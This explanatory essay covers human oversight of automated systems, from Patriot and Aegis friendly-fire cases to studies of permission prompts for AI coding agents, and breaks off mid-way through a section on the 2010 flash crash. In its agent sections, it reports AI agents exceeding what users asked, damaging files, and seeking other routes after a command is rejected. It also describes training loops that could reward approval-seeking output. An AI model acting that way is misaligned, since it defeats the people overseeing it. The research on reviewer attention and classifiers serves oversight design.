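Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a single ship against threats within a kilometre or two. Aegis connects the radars, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system on land. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) notes that all three can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. People set those conditions beforehand, and the operating mode determines whether the machine waits for a person before engaging.

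| System | Modes in which a person must act before it fires | Mode in which it fires unless a person stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual: the computer recommends firing and an operator presses the button | Automatic: an operator can order the gun to hold fire |
| Aegis | Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, which automate progressively more of the preparation | Auto-Special |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Automatic |

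The Phalanx gun picks targets mainly by their speed and course and doesn't check whether they are friendly. In February 1991 the battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile, and the Phalanx on a nearby US frigate, which was on automatic, fired at the cloud. Several rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. An operator can't stop a burst that lasts only a second or two, so the crew made the decision that mattered earlier, when they left the gun on automatic so close to another ship.

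Aegis gives the captain finer control. The ship's officers write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that select tracks by features such as speed, altitude, direction and the lack of a friendly reply. Paul Scharre explains in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a crew can apply Auto-Special to one kind of threat and keep a person in the loop for others. A separate switch blocks all launches in any mode.

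Patriot gives its operators less choice. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and its software more easily mistakes one object for another.

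An operator who must approve a launch has to act before the incoming missile gets too close, while one with a veto has to act before the defence software fires. That may be only a few seconds after the software classifies the track, even if the target is still far away. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, which gives them up to 20 more seconds if it has 20 kilometres to travel at 1,000 metres a second.

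When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complex to do by hand. The Army was pleased with the results. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that crews would trust the machine too much. An expanded version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), appeared after Patriot missiles had killed three allied airmen.

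### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, in line with their rules of engagement.

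The inquiry summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that most of what went wrong had gone wrong earlier:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought it should have covered only the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
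- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

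The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. One figure may cover the whole approach and the other only the final step, but neither report explains the difference. A minute would have been enough to press a button, and even to wait a little. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

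The crew therefore had the power to hold fire and, on the British figure, some time to use it, but they had no reason to doubt the screen. An aircraft with a broken transponder looks just like an enemy that doesn't reply, and the crew didn't have the equipment that might have helped them tell the difference. The case suggests that a veto is of little use without independent information. People may be able to use one when they have that information, since the inquiry also concluded that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the jet.

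### The order to bring launchers to ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders improvised a way for a person to review any further shots before they were fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor flew to where the software had predicted a ballistic missile would be, turned on its own seeker and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

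An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley argued that this was unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The standby arrangement worked mechanically, since nothing fired until a person gave an order. It failed because the person giving the order either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The case shows that a safeguard can fail when a command that a person intends as "prepare" makes the machine fire. It's poor evidence about human judgement, because nobody asked the director whether he wanted to shoot. If the screen had displayed that question, he might have refused.

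### One mistake in 20,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, compared the shootdowns with the amount of air traffic. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one for every 20,000 flights, which would be an impressive error rate for most software. Yet because enemy missiles were so rare, two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, killed friends. An operator who had rejected every alarm that led to a shot would have saved both aircraft but let nine missiles through. To be useful, a veto has to distinguish false alarms from real ones, so suspicion alone isn't enough. (The crews may also have rejected other false alarms, which these totals leave out.)

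The proportion of engagements that are mistakes depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 ballistic missiles at defended areas, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 per cent of engagements, and a pause before each shot would have been much more dangerous. The Defense Science Board similarly said that a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit heavy missile attacks but had suited conditions in Iraq poorly. It asked for more operator control, better transponders, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air-defence systems.

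After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, but Iraq launched no more that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned whether approval from the Air Force would have come in time. Hawley thinks approval would often come too late.

The Army added a command centre to give battalions a fuller picture, revised the software and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But when the Army tested the changes in 2006, Hawley's team still saw friendly aircraft shot down far too often. In 2017 he reported that similar errors continued in tests that departed from the script, that training had not become much longer, and that operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In a letter in *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley said the Army was slowly backing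 away from using Patriot in fully automatic mode.

Hawley had been warning the Army since 1992, so he isn't neutral, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry made much the same criticisms. Hawley's harshest conclusion is that with a poorly trained crew, Patriot is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode is selected.

### The airliner that was climbing

People can also make the error themselves. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards his ship.

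The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's tapes that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But operators told Rogers that it was descending and had sent a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft near the airport where the flight took off, because an operator had left his equipment querying that area. The large displays in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so he depended on what his crew called out.

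Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, nearly four times as long as even the British figure for the Tornado. He also had to authorise the shot, not just have the chance to veto it, and he still made a worse mistake than the Patriot crews. Because Rogers made the decision himself, a rule requiring a human to decide would have changed nothing on the Vincennes.

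Aegis might not have spared the airliner either. It had measured the aircraft's altitude and recorded its codes, but it had not classified the aircraft as harmless. In automatic mode, it would have applied whatever rule the crew had written, and officers who expected an attack might have written a bad one. The commander of the nearby frigate Sides correctly judged that the aircraft wasn't a threat. The case is a better argument for putting altitude on the captain's display than for removing the captain from the decision to fire.

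### The Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, whose pilot had a hand on the ejection handle. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had attacked the ships that night.

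U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 on too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion and a crew that didn't challenge the mistake forcefully enough. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more of the findings. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its data link had repeatedly failed, and the people on watch didn't know that its friend-or-foe system wasn't working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

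The captain decided to fire. Investigators concluded that this was wrong given all the information available to him, but they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of events. The Navy replaced him about a month later. It has also spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including a problem with friend-or-foe identification that affected other ships too.

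The attempt to stop the firing also went badly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but a battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. An interceptor fired at a jet near the carrier reaches it in well under a minute, so an order to stop that has to pass through a confused command chain arrives too late.

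As with the Vincennes, a person chose to shoot, so the case provides little evidence about fully automatic fire. But it suggests that, even after 36 years of improvements in computers, a captain still could not reliably tell when his information was wrong. The Tornado's crew and the watch on the Gettysburg each believed that a broken identification system was working.

### Why watching a machine is hard

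The general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", a question psychologists had been studying for decades.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer automates a task because people do it unreliably, then leaves a person to supervise the machine and handle whatever the designer couldn't automate. Those are usually the hardest cases, and the person's skills have faded from lack of use. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that a highly reliable system may need the most investment in training,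 because its operators get so little practice. She argued from experience in process plants and reported no experiment, but her account closely fits the Patriot crews.

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on attention, published in 1948, to find out why wartime radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far. The pointer made 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour session, which is far shorter than an air-defence shift. The volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each half-hour after that.

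Air-defence operators have an easier job than Mackworth's volunteers in one respect, because the machine marks a threat with a symbol or an alarm and they don't have to notice a faint signal. But they do have to disbelieve that alert when it is wrong, so automation bias is a more important danger than fading attention.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this bias with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and half had only the gauges. All of them knew that the gauges were accurate. On six occasions the aid gave no alert for an event that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, compared with 59 per cent for students with it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, and students followed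 it about 65 per cent of the time.

Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professionals make similar mistakes. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message while their other instruments showed a normal engine. All who received it shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, they acted on one wrong indication, but unlike that crew, they had the contrary evidence in front of them.

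Researchers have measured how long drivers of partly automated cars take to resume control. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to a request to take over, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency to respond to, some took as long as 25.7 seconds. Regaining stable control takes longer than taking the wheel, and Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to do it.

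A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers the last 25 kilometres in less time than that. The comparison is rough, since drivers in simulators are amateurs who may be reading or playing a game, while a crew that expects an attack is already watching its screens. But although pressing a hold-fire button is like touching the wheel, the crew must first work out whether to press it, which is more like regaining control. The studies give little reason to expect that a crew could do this within 11 seconds.

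### Golden Dome

The United States is designing a much larger system with the same problem. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to protect the whole country with sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. In August 2025 officials gave no details of how artificial intelligence would help control its fire, according to Defense One (2025). Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton wanted people to move from "in the loop" to on the loop. His firm has since won a contract for prototype space-based interceptors, so it has a commercial interest in how the system is supervised.

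On 11 August 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said he wants operators to select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and to increase it as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. In September he said that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop", according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026). Gopalaswamy and Dant support the project but expect that a large attack would leave no time for a person to decide on each shot. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, wants a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

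Guetlein's adjustable setting is sensible in principle, and ships' crews already use Aegis in this way. In peacetime, nearly every launch the satellites detect will be a test or a space mission, so the ratio of harmless objects to missiles will be even higher than it was over Iraq. In a heavy attack, missiles will outnumber harmless objects, and people will die if the defence responds late.

But people must also decide in time to change the setting, and the F/A-18's pilot died because a supervisor lost track of the mode. Golden Dome would connect Patriot, Aegis and several other systems. If each kept its own modes, the same order could have different effects on different weapons, so every operator would need to see what each weapon will do next.

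Interceptors in orbit leave the least time, because they are meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds and satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track. An interceptor 500 kilometres away that averages four kilometres a second needs 125 seconds to arrive. That leaves ten seconds to decide whether to fire, and a commander who starts with the system on manual would have to use some of that time to change the setting.

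## Do people catch dangerous actions when software agents ask for approval?

A coding agent that asks permission to run a command waits for the answer, so a programmer can take ten minutes to think, which is more time than air-defence crews ever have. Approval prompts therefore show how well people control individual actions when the difficulty is the number of requests rather than the time available to answer each one.

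In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people catch dangerous actions in permission prompts, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

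The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how the two sets of answers overlapped, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

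The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too. Using these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but part of the drop may be because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session.

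Fatigue can't be the whole explanation. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved five in six dangerous commands.

### Why a fresh reviewer approves a dangerous command

The prompts themselves may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the user approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. A prompt shows the command, but not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, and spending longer reading the prompt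 wouldn't reveal what that code does.

These reports come from people who had already lost or damaged files, so they don't show how often approval goes wrong. They suggest that some users miss dangerous actions because they lack information, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, rather than because they aren't paying attention. A rest break wouldn't help those users, but a prompt listing the files they were about to lose might.

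The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they may reasonably have approved commands that they would have rejected on their own computers. Real users might therefore catch more dangerous commands, but many of them no longer review commands at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking.

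### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for hours. The outside firm recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but the study appeared in a product announcement that doesn't list the commands.

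The design may also have made the classifier look better than it is. The classifier mainly checks whether the user asked for an action, so a dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task is easy for it to catch. In real work, the dangerous command often arises from the request itself. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of an earlier version of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks of this sort and found that the classifier missed far more than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported.

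Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constantly asking for approval doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits their scope and doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance.

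From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but would not be enough evidence on its own, because nobody assigned these users to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

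The study's catch rate of 13.6 per cent casts some doubt on Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is defensible if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system and expects trouble, but the study didn't test people under those conditions.

### An independent experiment with a different result

No outside team appears to have repeated the test with professional developers. The closest experiment is in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people with no professional software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending email and spending money. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

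One group approved or rejected every action, and a model reviewed each action for another group. The remaining participants set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who reviewed every action blocked 142 of 238 overreach actions (about 60 per cent), more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. The model's reviews blocked about 54 per cent, but with groups of this size the difference may well be chance.

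Several differences could explain why these reviewers did so much better. They saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, and the prompts described each action in plain language. They had also practised on examples of each consequence before the simulated day began. Above all, more than a third of the actions were overreach. Reviewers who find something wrong every few minutes have more reason to keep looking than those who have just approved 50 harmless commands in a row. Ordinary coding work is closer to Anthropic's study in this respect. Still, Yan's results show that the 13.6 per cent rate isn't fixed, and that better prompts might raise it a good deal.

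The people who set rules in advance blocked only about 40 per cent of overreach, but they had mostly not used policy-level oversight. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to decide at the moment of action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, people explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People left to write their own rules tend to postpone the decision, whereas a company's security team might have chosen "never" more often.

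Yan's result also fits poorly with a simple theory of fatigue. People with rules saw about 11 prompts, compared with about 18 for those who reviewed everything, yet they approved more overreach. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't establish why.

### Users reject plans far more often than commands

Claude Code can show the user a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action. This difference may be useful in choosing between controlling each action and controlling the policy behind it, because it suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is large enough to deserve it.

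There are good reasons to expect users to catch more dangerous actions when they review a plan than when they approve each command. A plan describes the purpose and approach, which the user knows more about than shell syntax. The user also sees it before anything has happened. Reviewing a single plan concentrates attention too, since a user with five minutes can spend all of it on the plan instead of six seconds on each of 50 prompts.

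But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as because it uses the wrong database or adds a feature nobody wanted. Anthropic would see 39 rejections for every 61 approvals if users asked for about two revisions for every three plans they finally accepted, which is ordinary editing. Users who ask for a plan may also be the ones who already intend to read it carefully.

The 3 per cent is just as ambiguous. If 97 per cent or more of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve at least 97 per cent of all the commands. The planted commands were needed to establish that some reviewers were clicking by reflex, because the approval rate alone can't show this.

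Anthropic planted dangerous steps only in single prompts, not in plans. The 39 per cent shows that users engage with plans, but not whether they would notice a step that wipes a server. Testing whether people catch danger better in plans would require planting dangerous steps in them and counting how many users object.

The agent may also not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A user who approves a plan to "remove old test data" can't tell from it which folder the agent will choose. Approving a plan sets a real limit only if separate software blocks actions outside it. Otherwise the plan is closer to an instruction that the user hopes the agent will obey.

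When a user rejects a command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. They also advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a tired user may approve the same kind of request 20 times without wanting the agent to stop asking.

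The practitioners in their study said they were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access and were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They said that how closely they checked depended on trust and time pressure as well as on risk. Anthropic's testers show how far behaviour can fall short of such accounts.

### When asking more often makes people less safe

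A company that worries about missed dangers might respond by sending more actions to a human reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model in which this eventually backfires. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for a certain number of reviews, *C*, and then deteriorates. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number *n* is

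reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions that he had labelled himself, 83 of which he counted as dangerous because they needed a person's approval or should never run. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. It sent actions above a threshold to the reviewer and let the rest run automatically. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen but sends the reviewer more harmless ones, which use up attention.

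For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64 per cent of the actions to review, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones (about 35 of 83) still got through. When the guard sent everything, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions (about 47) got through. With twice the capacity, 22 per cent got through at the best threshold and 39 per cent when everything went to review.

This is a simulation, and Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The result depends on that assumption, because sending reviewers everything would be the safest choice if they didn't tire. His curve also looks quite different from the only available data. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and loses 80 points over 40 reviews, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17 per cent and lost about 12 points over roughly 50 prompts.

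The model is more useful as a way of thinking about attention. It assumes that a reviewer's attention is limited, so an unnecessary prompt uses some of it up even when the reviewer answers correctly. This loss may be greater in ordinary work than in Turan's set, where two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. When nearly all actions are harmless, most extra prompts use up attention without helping the reviewer catch a dangerous one.

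It also assumes that people agree on what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer marked 45 as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did, but a firm that wants to set a threshold first has to decide whose judgement to match.

### What experienced users do instead

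People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when something seems wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40 per cent. The share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which the user interrupts the agent also rises, from 5 to about 9 per cent over a similar range of experience.

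Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. In the terms used for weapons, these users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. The company argues that regulators should focus on whether a person is in a position to intervene, and shouldn't require people to approve every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* read the same figures less generously, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still run without interruption.

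The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed. People seem to watch agents mainly to get the work done properly, which makes it more likely that they reject plans for that reason too.

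A user who interrupts an agent instead of approving each action must also react before the harm is done. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is long enough to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, but a single destructive command can finish before the user reacts. Experienced users who watch instead of approving are in effect relying on the agent's mistakes being slow or reversible. That is reasonable for most coding, because programmers can test the result and restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, though Claude made that classification and couldn't see what happened afterwards. At 2,880 actions a day, that rate would still mean 23 irreversible actions.

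Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more correction, and that the habit may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, a lawyer can't test a contract by running it, as a programmer can with code.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Experience might also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, reasoning that as an agent takes over more of the work, its reviewer loses more of the skill she needs to catch its rare failures.

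Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as users' approval, a step that Bainbridge's factories didn't have. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward the model for producing it. The next version would then get approval more easily without deserving it, and its reviewers would look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop but don't measure it in a deployed agent.

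The evidence for lost skills is suggestive but mostly indirect. It includes a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, a very different task from reviewing code. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They rightly point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. But Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervise, so some adaptation is under way, whether or not it makes them safer.

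They group their remedies under six headings:

- Friction at chosen moments: the reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or has to say what assumption her approval rests on.
- Better decisions to review: the agent works within set bounds, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the reviewer sees related changes together as one batch.
- Monitoring the reviewer: the firm tracks review times and rejection rates, and plants known errors.
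- Training: reviewers regularly do the task without AI and practise spotting fluent mistakes.
- Scheduling: breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes jobs.
- Roles: the reviewer has the right expertise, doesn't gain from approving, and has no output target that punishes care.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, some of these measures seem to matter more than others. A break that fully restored a tired tester would raise her catch rate from about 5 to about 17 per cent, which is still very poor. Reviewing in batches and leaving routine checks to software might help even a fresh reviewer, because they change what the reviewer sees. The rule about roles is hard to apply to a programmer working alone, who is both the user waiting for the result and the only person checking it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance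 that managers could use against them, and that people may dislike tools that make them think harder.

A firm can learn quickly by planting errors. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a planted error, and any company could run the same test on its own staff and code. If a company planted 20 commands a month, a team that did no better than Anthropic's testers would stop about three, compared with about ten for a team that caught half.

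## Do limits set in advance hold in conditions nobody foresaw?

Even a team that caught half the dangerous commands would need something to stop the rest, and a limit can do that without anyone watching. Financial markets are a good place to see how well limits work, because trading firms and exchanges have used them for decades, computers record the time of every order, and regulators publish long reports when something goes badly wrong. Those reports cover a crash across the US market in 2010, a broker's runaway software in 2012 and a trader's typing error in 2022.

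### A sale with one limit

US share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010 because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so selling E-minis helps protect a share portfolio if the market falls. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, said the sale hedged part of a $75 billion portfolio.

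The program limited only how fast it sold. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. Neither the price nor the time the sale was taking affected this rate, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

Traders often tie the pace of a large sale to trading volume, because high volume usually means many willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program offers 900 in the next, and if trading slows to 2,000, it offers 180. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from fast traders who bought the program's contracts and resold them almost at once, often to one another. Each resale counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

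A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *B* be the volume per minute without the program, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in all. Total volume then settles at

volume = *B* ÷ (1 − 0.09 × *m*).

If every contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, *m* is 1 and volume rises by only a tenth. If each contract changes hands five times, volume rises by about 80 per cent, and if *m* is 10, volume rises to ten times its original level. If *m* is above about 11, volume never settles, because each minute's sales add enough volume to make the next minute's sales even larger. The formula leaves out everyone else who was selling that afternoon, so it doesn't reconstruct the crash, but it does show that 9 per cent of volume is a very loose limit when the machine's own sales can raise the volume.

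E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the average, according to CFTC staff figures in *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, an account by FIA, a futures trade association. The program finished the sale in about 20 minutes. At average volume, the same rule would have spread it over more than three hours. When the same firm made a similar sale within the previous year, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, according to the joint report. For that sale, the firm used people as well as several programs, which took account of price and time.

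### From the first sale to the five-second pause

The joint report divides the fall in the E-mini price into stages:

1. From 2:32 to 2:41, high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. The high-frequency firms built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts.
2. From 2:41 to 2:44, those firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk, while the program kept selling. The price fell by about 3 per cent.
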